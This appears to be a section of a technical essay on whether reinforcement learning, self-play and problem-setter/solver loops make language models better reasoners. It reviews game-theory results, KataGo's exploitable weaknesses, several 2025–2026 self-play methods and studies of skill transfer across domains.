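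Part of the dispute comes from the choice of k, the number of attempts allowed. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts then rises from 2.5 to 92 percent, which looks like a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly have solved it too, so the same change looks like amplification of an existing ability. A random AlphaZero network also has some tiny chance of playing a perfect game, but people don't usually describe its training as merely bringing out what was there. The important question is how rare successes can be before training can no longer find them.

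Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the gains from more computing power depend on the starting model. Reinforcement learning amplifies whole solutions that the model sometimes produces. A model that has every separate skill but never combines them never earns a reward, so it may learn nothing. In Qu's small synthetic tests, a little supervised practice at combining the skills was enough for reinforcement learning to continue the improvement. If a skill itself is missing, the model probably needs more training data first.

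### Whether this is the scaling the bitter lesson needs

Measurements on language models show that pass@1 rises with computing power on problems that a program can check. OpenAI's charts cover about a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute and a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. No comparable curve exists for pass@256. In published experiments on small models, plain reinforcement learning has mostly left pass@256 unchanged or lowered it.

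Logarithmic returns alone don't contradict Sutton's argument, which assumes that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Exponentially falling prices and logarithmic returns together give steady progress, though it may be slow. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a fixed budget buys ten times as much after about 6.6 years. At Ord's rate of roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase, that is about 2.4 points of AIME accuracy a year. Actual progress was much faster because developers were also raising reinforcement learning from a tiny share of their spending to a large one, which they can do only once.

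For the bitter lesson to apply, the curve must also rise without more human knowledge. Jones's players met this condition because they had only the rules of Hex. In language models, the curve for reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models pretrained on more tokens improved faster with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and that models that predicted text better ended up with higher scores. These results fit the moderate claim well but don't support the strong one.

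More computing power is also not enough if the problems stay the same. Chen and colleagues ran 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems. After the fifth pass, the model's success on those problems rose from 69 to 77 percent, but its accuracy on new ones stayed at about 72 percent. Jones's players avoided this problem through self-play.

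## Self-play between rivals and between problem-setter and solver

Self-play kept giving AlphaZero positions it had not seen. Researchers have tried to give language models a similar supply of new material by having copies of a model compete or bargain with each other, or by having one copy write problems for another to solve.

### What self-play guarantees in a zero-sum game

In the simplest form of self-play, an agent keeps training against the latest version of itself. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as the famous example. Checkers, chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, which have a mathematical property that most other games lack.

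Let u(x, y) be the average result for a player who uses strategy x against an opponent who uses strategy y. The opponent's average result is then −u(x, y). The minimax theorem states that

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y)

The left side is the best average a player can secure when her opponent knows her strategy and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is her best average when she knows her opponent's strategy and he has picked the one that limits her most. Because the two sides are equal, neither player loses by announcing an optimal strategy in advance. When both players use such strategies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

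In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win with rock counts two points and any other win counts one. Someone who plays each option a third of the time loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock. The equilibrium strategy is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. It averages exactly zero points against rock, paper, scissors or any mixture of them.

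Self-play aims for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Suppose training on a two-player zero-sum game, with rules that treat both players alike, settles on a strategy x, and no other strategy does better against x than x itself does. Since x averages zero against itself, every opponent averages zero or less against x. Whatever the opponent loses x gains, so x averages zero or more against every opponent, including ones it has never met. The last step fails in games that aren't zero-sum, because a limit on how well an opponent can do doesn't show how well x does.

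Self-play training doesn't always settle on one strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that only ever finds the best reply to its latest self would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. In fictitious play, each player instead chooses the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, presents the convergence of fictitious play and the minimax theorem as two results that hold for zero-sum games but not for games in general.

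In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown*, Brown explains that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a player won't lose on average over many games, though they can still lose a single hand of poker. His poker program Libratus was built on this theory. The equilibrium strategy doesn't necessarily win the most. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win a point every round.

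### Flaws in superhuman Go programs

The guarantee holds for the equilibrium itself, and large programs only approximate it. Researchers showed how much this matters by training an attacker solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly by self-play. The attacker won almost all its games against KataGo, yet amateurs could beat the attacker. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until the attacker captured it. People later learned the strategy and used it to beat strong programs without a computer's help during the game.

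Developers then trained KataGo on positions of this type, and researchers tried a different network design and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but freshly trained attackers still beat every defended program in most games, often with a variation on the same ring.

Despite these flaws, the programs remain far stronger than any human in ordinary play. But the flaws show that a program which plays only opponents like itself gets little practice in positions that such opponents never create. These gaps persisted even in Go, which has a fixed board and exact rules. A language model faces a much larger variety of situations, and its users do not behave like copies of it.

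### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 dollars and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so the game is not zero-sum.

Suppose two copies of a model learn this game by playing each other for money. The responder finds that accepting one dollar pays more than refusing it, so it learns to accept any offer above zero. The proposer finds that small offers succeed, so it learns to make smaller ones. The pair ends near a 99 to 1 split, the equilibrium that *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* derives for a self-interested responder.

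*The Ultimatum Game* notes that people often refuse low offers because they find them unfair. As an invented example, suppose people accept one dollar of a 100-dollar pot 10 percent of the time and 40 dollars 95 percent of the time. A proposer that learned through self-play to offer one dollar would earn 9.90 dollars a game on average, while one that offered 40 dollars would earn 57. More self-play won't fix the mistake, because neither copy of the model has information about how people respond to low offers.

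In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who departs from the equilibrium can only help the player who sticks to it, whereas a responder who departs from the equilibrium in the ultimatum game hurts both players. Brown's argument about self-play depends on this difference. In *Noam Brown's interview with Latent.space*, a newsletter's account of the conversation, he says that outside two-player zero-sum games, nobody wants a very defensive policy and self-play leads to "really weird behavior".

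A listener's notes on a lecture Brown gave at Berkeley, *Lecture 06* (2025), record his view that people's intuition about self-play is overfitted to Go and chess. The notes also compare three stages in the development of AlphaGo and language models. Both began with human data, and both then gained from heavy computation when used, through tree search for AlphaGo and chains of thought for language models. AlphaGo's third stage was self-play, which had no equivalent in language models as of October 2025.

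### Deal or No Deal

Most uses of language are at least partly cooperative, so the theory gives little reason to expect self-play to help. In earlier experiments, agents that learned to communicate through self-play invented codes that people couldn't read, and even agents that started from human language drifted away from it. *Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum post by an outsider to the field, compares the agents to an isolated community that develops its own dialect, and attributes the drift to conversation having no equivalent of checkmate.

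*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tests self-play with a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, totaling at most 10. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a claim. If the claims don't add up exactly to the items available, both players score zero.

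The game is useful for this question because a single number, λ, changes how competitive it is. If X is the value of a player's own items and Y the value of the other player's, the reward is

R = X + λY

Suppose a deal gives one player items worth 10 to her and the other player items worth 6 to him. With λ = 0, the game is the original one and they score 10 and 6. With λ = 1, it is fully cooperative and both score 16. With λ = −1, it is zero-sum and they score 4 and −4.

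Liao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with no example dialogues. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies played 500 games, and the model then trained on the dialogues that scored above average. They also paid 60 people to play a total of 1,175 games against the models.

| Version of the game | Against itself, before | Against itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
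| Original (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The best possible averages in self-play are 7.5 for the original game and 15 for the cooperative one. The trained GPT-3.5 also scored higher than GPT-4, which averaged 4.3 and 8.8 without training. Self-play therefore helped in two games where no theorem predicts it should, and much of the gain remained with human partners. However, the cooperative model's scores with people began to fall before the tenth round.

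Self-play failed in the zero-sum version, the only one to which the theory applies. The average score in that version is always zero, so Liao and colleagues measured progress by playing the model against GPT-4. The model got better at reaching agreements with its own copy but didn't improve against GPT-4, and in early tests it often couldn't reach a deal with a person.

The rules help explain why a guarantee was of so little use here. A player who always claims every item can't lose the zero-sum version, and she never has to negotiate. If the other player claims anything, both score zero, and if he claims nothing, she gets everything. A zero-sum game teaches a skill only if playing it well requires that skill, as Go requires reading positions many moves ahead.

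The gains in the other two versions were also more basic than they appear from the scores. Before training, the model reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8 percent of games, often because it invented items or forgot its own values. After training, it reached valid agreements in 96 percent of games in the original version and 91 percent in the cooperative version. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. When they first trained the model on 300 successful games between people, it scored 4.8 against human opponents before any self-play, and self-play raised that only to 5.7.

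Liao and colleagues also tried two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but these scored above zero too rarely for the first round of training to improve them. Other projects, such as SPIRAL, have tested whether competition between language models teaches skills that carry over to other tasks.

### One copy writes the problems

Mathematics and programming have no opponent, but one copy of a model can write a problem and another can try to solve it. Researchers call the first copy the proposer or challenger and the second the solver.

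The obvious way to make this a zero-sum game would be to reward the setter whenever the solver fails. The setter would then win by writing impossible or meaningless problems, and the solver would learn nothing. Most developers instead reward the setter for problems of medium difficulty. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the setter's reward is

r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

The best problems for the setter are those the solver gets right half the time. This target also suits GRPO, under which the solver learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score.

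| Share solved, s | Setter's reward | Chance that 8 attempts all get the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

As the solver improves, a problem it used to solve half the time becomes easy and gives the setter less reward, so the setter has to write harder ones. Difficulty therefore rises with the solver's skill, as it did for AlphaZero when its opponent improved. But the setter and solver are not playing a zero-sum game, so the minimax guarantee does not apply, and there is no proof that the loop must produce a strong reasoner.

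The reward also measures only difficulty. Suppose the setter writes a word problem that leaves out a detail, and the solver guesses between two readings. The solver will be right about half the time, and the setter will get the full reward for a bad question. The loop needs another way to check that a problem makes sense and that its answer is right, and methods differ most in how they do this.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

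In Absolute Zero, released in 2025, a model writes reasoning tasks about code and then tries to solve them. A program that runs code checks that each task is valid and later checks the model's answers. No person writes any task or solution. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared two released Absolute Zero models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had ordinary post-training on instructions.

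| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Absolute Zero | Absolute Zero, coder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90.2% | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 73.5% | 74.4% | 72.6% |
| Hardest level of MATH | 49.7% | 32.8% | 40.1% |
| Word problems with tables | 91.9% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 18.1% | 5.1% | 8.5% |

Training on self-written code tasks alone matched ordinary post-training on MATH500 and fell well short on the other four tests. Qi and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. Absolute Zero started from a base model with no instruction training, so the table doesn't show how much its self-play loop added. The two MATH500 scores for Absolute Zero come from its developers' report.

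R-Zero, also from 2025, does not use the code runner. The solver answers each question many times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. This majority voting helps when the solver is usually right, but reinforces common mistakes when it isn't. Suppose the right answer is 15, but in eight attempts the solver answers 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. R-Zero would train the solver to answer 12, and it would give the setter the full reward because half the attempts gave the most common answer.

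*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares R-Zero with methods that add outside text. One of these, SPICE, gives the setter documents from a curated collection. The paper's own method, also called WIST, has the setter search the web. In both, the setter writes a question and answer from a document, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. The scores are averages over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

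| Base model | No training | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

R-Zero improved every model by 3 to 9 points, and the outside text added another 0.5 to 2.7. The R-Zero gains were uneven. Qwen3-4B went from 57 to 77 percent on MATH500 but only from 9.5 to 10.3 percent on the 2024 AIME. OctoThinker-3B rose from 2.0 to 20.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the gain probably came from the model learning to answer in the required form.

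Li, Li and colleagues argue that tasks a model writes entirely from its own knowledge drift and get worse over repeated rounds. Web text should help most in subjects the model knows less well. When they directed WIST at medicine, it raised Qwen3-8B's score there by 14.8 points.

Another response to bad questions is to reward the setter for teaching. In *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a coach model writes problems for a player model, which again learns from majority answers. The coach's reward for a problem is the player's average score on it multiplied by the player's change in accuracy on a fixed set of test questions. A coach that writes confusing problems gets no reward, even if the player finds them suitably hard. The method raised the score of a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters by 4.9 points on average. But the coach first trained on 4,000 existing problems, so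 "data-free" describes at most the training after that, which still relies on test questions with known answers.

### Problem-setters that act before they ask

Majority voting is even less reliable for tasks that take many actions, such as moving money between apps and then emailing a receipt. A setter that only reads a description of the apps often can't tell which tasks are possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making the setter do the task first.

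The setter explores a simulated environment, announces a task and carries it out. The program saves the environment's final state, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching state from the same starting point. The setter can also save states along the way as subtasks. If a solver fails a task with three subtasks but completes two, it earns two-thirds of a point instead of zero. The solver can therefore learn through GRPO from a group of attempts that all failed, as long as some got further than others.

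The setter earns the medium-difficulty reward, plus bonuses for declaring subtasks and for using a variety of actions. Liu and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and AppWorld (tasks across several phone-style apps). They used 4-billion-parameter models for the first two and a 30-billion-parameter model for the AppWorld figures below.

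| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks written by people | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then tasks written by people | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

The 3-point gap on AppWorld between Explorer-Zero and training on human tasks is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. The gaps on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are larger. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every benchmark, which suggests that the models learned something from self-written tasks that they did not learn from human tasks.

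Liu and colleagues found that AppWorld success was 29.5 percent when the setter wrote tasks without first acting in the environment and the solver's most common final state was treated as correct. Success rose to 45.8 percent when the setter acted first, and to 59.7 percent when subtasks were added. Most of the benefit came from the environment, which shows the setter what is possible and records exactly what happened. People had to build that environment, and AppWorld's creators reported five months of work on its data, though Explorer-Zero used none of their tasks for training.

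### Self-play on a single problem

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loop to prepare a model for one hard problem, rather than for general use like the methods above. AlphaProof also did this, by training on variants of the problem, but it could check its final proof with Lean. Test-Time Self-Play is meant for target problems whose answers nobody can check.

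They used competitive programming problems and the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, with a separate small set of adjustable parameters for each role. The method has four steps:

1. The setter reads the target problem and the solver's record on earlier practice problems. It then thinks of a related practice problem and writes a program that solves it.
2. The setter writes the final problem statement and test inputs to fit that program. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct outputs, so the tests always agree with the program even if the setter misunderstood its own idea.
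3. The solver makes eight attempts at each practice problem and earns a point for each attempt that passes all the tests.
4. The setter earns 1 − 2|s − ½| for each valid problem and a penalty for each invalid one. Both roles then train with GRPO.

The solver also repeats older practice problems that it solves between 10 and 80 percent of the time. After 50 rounds it attempts the target.

In one case, the target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers from the list that includes it. One of the setter's practice problems is to find the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in the list, and another is to count how many of the numbers each divisor divides. A third is to find the largest divisor of each number that also divides at least K numbers in the list. This third problem is the target restated with the main idea filled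 in, so the setter must be able to find that idea to write such a problem.

Yoshiyama and colleagues tested 28 problems that Qwen3-8B solved between 0 and 70 percent of the time. Their method raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points when it had no way to check answers to the target problem. It also had the best average at every other level of checking they tried. Performance improved mostly in the first 10 rounds, then levelled off.

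Majority voting did slightly better than self-play on problems where the model's most common solution was right. It did much worse where a wrong solution was more common, while self-play still worked reasonably well. The interpreter can verify answers to the practice problems, so they can move the model away from a common mistake, which a vote among its own answers cannot do.

The method's average gain was about zero on nine problems that the model solved at most 10 percent of the time. When a strong checker was available, sampling answers from the untrained model did slightly better than the method. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that self-play can make a model's occasional success consistent, but that a model with almost no chance of success needs outside information or a much stronger search.

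The method also takes a lot of computation to produce a single answer. The solver writes 48 × 8 = 384 programs a round, or 19,200 in 50 rounds. The untrained model solved the hardest of the 28 problems about 0.2 percent of the time, so sampling 19,200 programs from it would produce around 38 correct ones. A developer with a good checker could pick these out, so the method is mainly useful where no such checker exists.

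### Where outside information enters

All these methods start with a model trained on human text and take in other information before or during the loop.

| Method | How it decides what is correct | Other outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A program that runs code | None beyond the pretrained model |
| R-Zero | The solver's most common answer | None beyond the pretrained model |
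| CPMöbius | The player's most common answer | 4,000 problems for the coach and a fixed test with known answers |
| WIST | The answer the setter took from a web page | Web text, and a subject chosen by the user |
| Explorer-Zero | The state the setter reached in the environment | An environment that people built |
| Test-Time Self-Play | A Python interpreter that runs the setter's program | The target problem |

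R-Zero comes closest to a closed loop, in which the model itself both sets the problems and judges the answers. A code interpreter adds little knowledge of the world, but it checks answers more reliably than a vote among the solver's own attempts because it never makes the solver's mistakes.

### How far a closed loop can go

Qi and colleagues measured what a model loses when it relies only on its own judgment. People still supplied the questions, but without answers, so the model had to produce all the solutions, marks and feedback.

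They mainly used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, A says that B is a knave, and B says that both of them are knights. If B were a knight, A would be a knight too, but then A's statement would be false. So B is a knave and A is a knight. Adding people makes a puzzle harder, and a program can generate and check any number of puzzles.

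The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each one many times. Qi and colleagues counted a solution as good if the model judged it correct at least 60 percent of the time, and as bad if the model judged it wrong at least 60 percent of the time. They dropped the rest, then trained the model to make its good solutions more probable than its bad ones. In a second method, the model wrote feedback on its own answers, revised them, and learned from cases in which it had judged the first version wrong and the revision right.

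They trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

| Training | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Own judgments, best cut-off | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own feedback and revisions | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| True labels, one round | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The smallest model learned almost nothing from itself because its judgments were too poor and its revisions often made correct answers wrong. The 12-billion-parameter model came within a point of its score with true labels, which supports the view that larger models need less outside checking.

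However, the true-label figure for the 12-billion-parameter model comes from one round of training, and further rounds with labels might have raised it. The 4-billion-parameter model gained a lot from further training with labels, reaching 53.3 percent after a second stage on puzzles with four or five people. The same two stages with self-judgment reached 44.8 percent, its best self-judged result. The self-judged figures are also slightly too high, because choosing the best cut-off required the true answers.

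Relative to the scores, the gap was widest on the hardest puzzles, although in points it was about as large on the easier ones. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.3 to 20.6 percent with self-judgment and to 28.2 percent with labels in both stages. Qi and colleagues also found that self-judgment raised accuracy on a single attempt but barely changed the share of puzzles the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. They think the model became more confident in solutions it could already find. Yue and colleagues found much the same when they trained with true labels, so self-judgment isn't the only possible cause.

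Gains were smaller still when the training questions had no answer that a program could check. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a general collection that included proofs and science questions. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on word problems with tables, but didn't improve on GSM8K. They suspect that the model can't tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one, though they couldn't rule out that the training questions were too unlike the tests. J-Zero, a related method from 2026, tries to supply that judgment by training a judge alongside the setter and the solver.

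## Whether skill from games and mathematics carries over to other tasks

Self-play and RLVR work best where something can check the model's answers, so researchers have mostly applied them to games, puzzles, mathematics and code. They lead to general reasoning only if the skill carries over to tasks left out of training (the Transfer premise).

### Three distances

How much a transfer result proves depends on how far the new task is from the training tasks:

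- Harder problems of the same kind. A model trains on 3 × 3 tic-tac-toe and then plays on a 5 × 5 board.
- Another verifiable domain. A model trains on tic-tac-toe and then takes a mathematics test. It needs different knowledge, but a program can still mark its answers.
- A task with no verifier. A model trains on mathematics and then advises a tenant or plans a research project, and no program can mark the result.

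The claim about general reasoning depends mainly on tasks with no verifier, because developers can train a model directly on the others.

### What a fair test needs

A base model, one that has had only pretraining, often does badly on tests for reasons unrelated to its reasoning ability. It may continue a question with another question, or never state its answer in the form the grading program expects. Almost any further training that rewards complete answers fixes this and raises scores on every test. A model that does better at mathematics after training on Connect Four may therefore have learned only to give complete answers in the expected form.

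To test a claim that search taught a model something, researchers should give a second copy the same training without the search. They should also repeat the test with several starting models, because some improve with almost any training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which random rewards, and even rewards known to be wrong, raised reasoning scores. The effect was often large in Qwen models and much smaller in other families.

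The last safeguard is a strong baseline. Four of the studies below started from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on MATH500 before training. It scored about 40, 56.4, 71.6 and 73.4 percent, presumably because the researchers used different prompts and different ways of reading its answers. A study that starts at 40 percent can report a gain of 25 points and still finish below where two of the others started.

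### Self-play on small language games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by having it play both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. They did not use tree search. After each game, training made the winner's moves and the reasoning written before them more probable, and the loser's less probable.

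The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so the method keeps a running average b of past results for each role in each game. It then scores a result R (+1, 0 or −1) as

A = R − b

If first players score 0.3 on average, a win for the first player counts as 0.7 and a win for the second as 1.3. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent.

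The study tested five starting models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. As a control, it trained copies of these models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Untrained | Imitation | Self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
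| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Self-play had a higher average than imitation for every model, and it also did better than training against a fixed opponent. A model trained only against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its gains levelled off, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the model won about half its games throughout because its opponent improved with it.

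Skill also carried over to harder games of the same kind. On a 5 × 5 tic-tac-toe board, the trained Qwen3-4B model scored 27.3 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the untrained model and 17.8 percent for the model trained by imitation.

Much of the gain on the mathematics tests may have little to do with the games. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that were already post-trained gained 2 points or less. Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0 to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. Liu and colleagues also played the trained model against Gemini 2.0 Flash in six games, three of which it had not trained on. It won 59.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 18.7 percent for the base model, but an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6 percent.

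Liu and colleagues argue that the games taught habits that are useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions, and found that splitting a problem into cases became common in both, appearing in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions late in training. Calculating expected values reached 78 percent in games but only 28 percent in mathematics. The habits grew together, but this doesn't establish that the games were necessary, because the study has no control that trained the same model for the same time on ordinary questions.

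The gains also began to level off with longer training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that extending the run would bring diminishing returns.

### How much does search contribute?

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* tests whether anything from AlphaZero-style search transfers to a language model. The researchers trained a separate MuZero-family network on each of four games: Connect Four, a simplified Othello, the domino game Domineering, and Tic-Tac-Chess, in which the pieces can also move like chess queens. Each network then played itself, with 50 simulations per move.

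A program turned each search into a short text that names the chosen move and, if the record includes them, one alternative and one reply by the opponent. The text leaves out the search's numbers. The program replayed the moves in the real game to check that they were legal. Little of the search's lookahead, which may have extended many moves, reaches the language model.

The main training method is on-policy self-distillation. The student, the model in training, is given only the position and generates its own answer. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, is also given the search text and computes how probable each token of the student's answer should be. Suppose the student has generated "I should play column" and gives c a probability of 0.5 and d 0.2 as the next token. The teacher might give d 0.8, because the search text shows that the search chose d. Training moves the student's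 probabilities towards the teacher's.

The most useful control replaces the search text with text based on a simple player that follows fixed rules instead of searching. Another control trains the model to copy the search texts directly. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Untrained | Copying search texts | Rule-based teacher | Search-based teacher | Search minus rules |
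|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking disabled | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking enabled | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 | −0.1 |

The largest gain is 12.5 points, on Qwen3-4B-Base. The rule-based teacher produced 9.8 of those points, so search accounts for the other 2.7, or 22 percent of the gain. Averaged over the four rows, the search-based teacher was ahead by about 0.8 points.

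Even the 2.7 points may not all come from search. The two teachers used positions from different games, and the search texts compare moves while the rule-based texts mostly justify a single move. Each training setup had only one run, with one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. In a separate set of tuning runs, lowering only the learning rate (the size of each training update) raised the mathematics average by 2.6 points. Training on more varied games, using 45 altered versions of five basic games, also added 2.6 points.

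Liu and colleagues' figures for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same six benchmarks average 32.4, not 24.1. Against that baseline, the search-trained model would gain about 4 points and the rule-trained model 1.5, though the comparison is rough because the two evaluations differ.

Search helped more in games than in mathematics. On 15 board games left out of training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 15 percent of the time before training, 35 percent after training with the rule-based teacher and 45 percent with the search-based one. The larger gain in games fits the idea that what a model learns from search mostly helps with tasks that resemble the search.

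### Training with verifiable rewards in one domain and testing in another

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The logic domain was Knights and Knaves, and the puzzle domain covered 36 other puzzle types. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
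|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles appears to have improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. But the model started at 36 to 42 percent on MATH500, and all four versions ended between 58 and 66 percent. Two other studies measured higher scores for the same model without additional training. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yang and colleagues report 82.8 percent for the model trained only on mathematics, so even their own evaluations are hard to compare.

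The untrained model scored 8 to 11 percent on GPQA, a science test, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to give answers in a usable form. After mathematics training it scored 19.6 percent, still worse than guessing.

Formatting is a less plausible explanation for the logic and puzzle results. Training on logic raised the logic score to 97.7 percent, while training on any other domain left it between 26 and 33 percent. Later training can also undo earlier gains. One model's science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 percent after further training on mathematics.

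Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains. They improved very little at logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, and answering questions about tables unless they trained on those tasks directly. Gains were largest on the easier mathematics and code tests, and much smaller on AIME problems and competitive programming.

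Specialised training could also worsen performance on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues restricted the mathematics training data to harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent on the 2024 AIME but fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. They also tested mathematics-focused models of the same size from two other developers on Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. Those models scored 1 percent or less, while a model trained on all six domains, including such puzzles, scored 39.4 percent.

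Both groups suspect that pretraining explains the pattern. Human text contains a great deal of mathematics and code, so reinforcement learning on almost anything can bring out abilities the model already has. It contains far fewer Zebra puzzles, so the model has to learn that skill directly. If this explanation is right, training on mathematics might also bring out skills in law and medicine, which fill a large share of human text too. But it would bring out what people have already written down, with little reason to expect the model to go beyond it. The explanation therefore gives mixed support to the moderate claim and none to the strong one.

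### Results with better baselines

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, took a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on instructions and trained it further only on puzzles. On a hard set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, its pass@32 rose by 7 points after supervised training on puzzle solutions and by 6 more after reinforcement learning. With further changes to the method, what they call the capability ceiling went from 16.0 to 36.0 percent.

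This result is better evidence for transfer between verifiable domains than any of the base-model results. A model whose output had only become tidier probably would not solve so many problems it had previously failed 32 times. However, part of the gain came from imitating solutions rather than from reinforcement learning.

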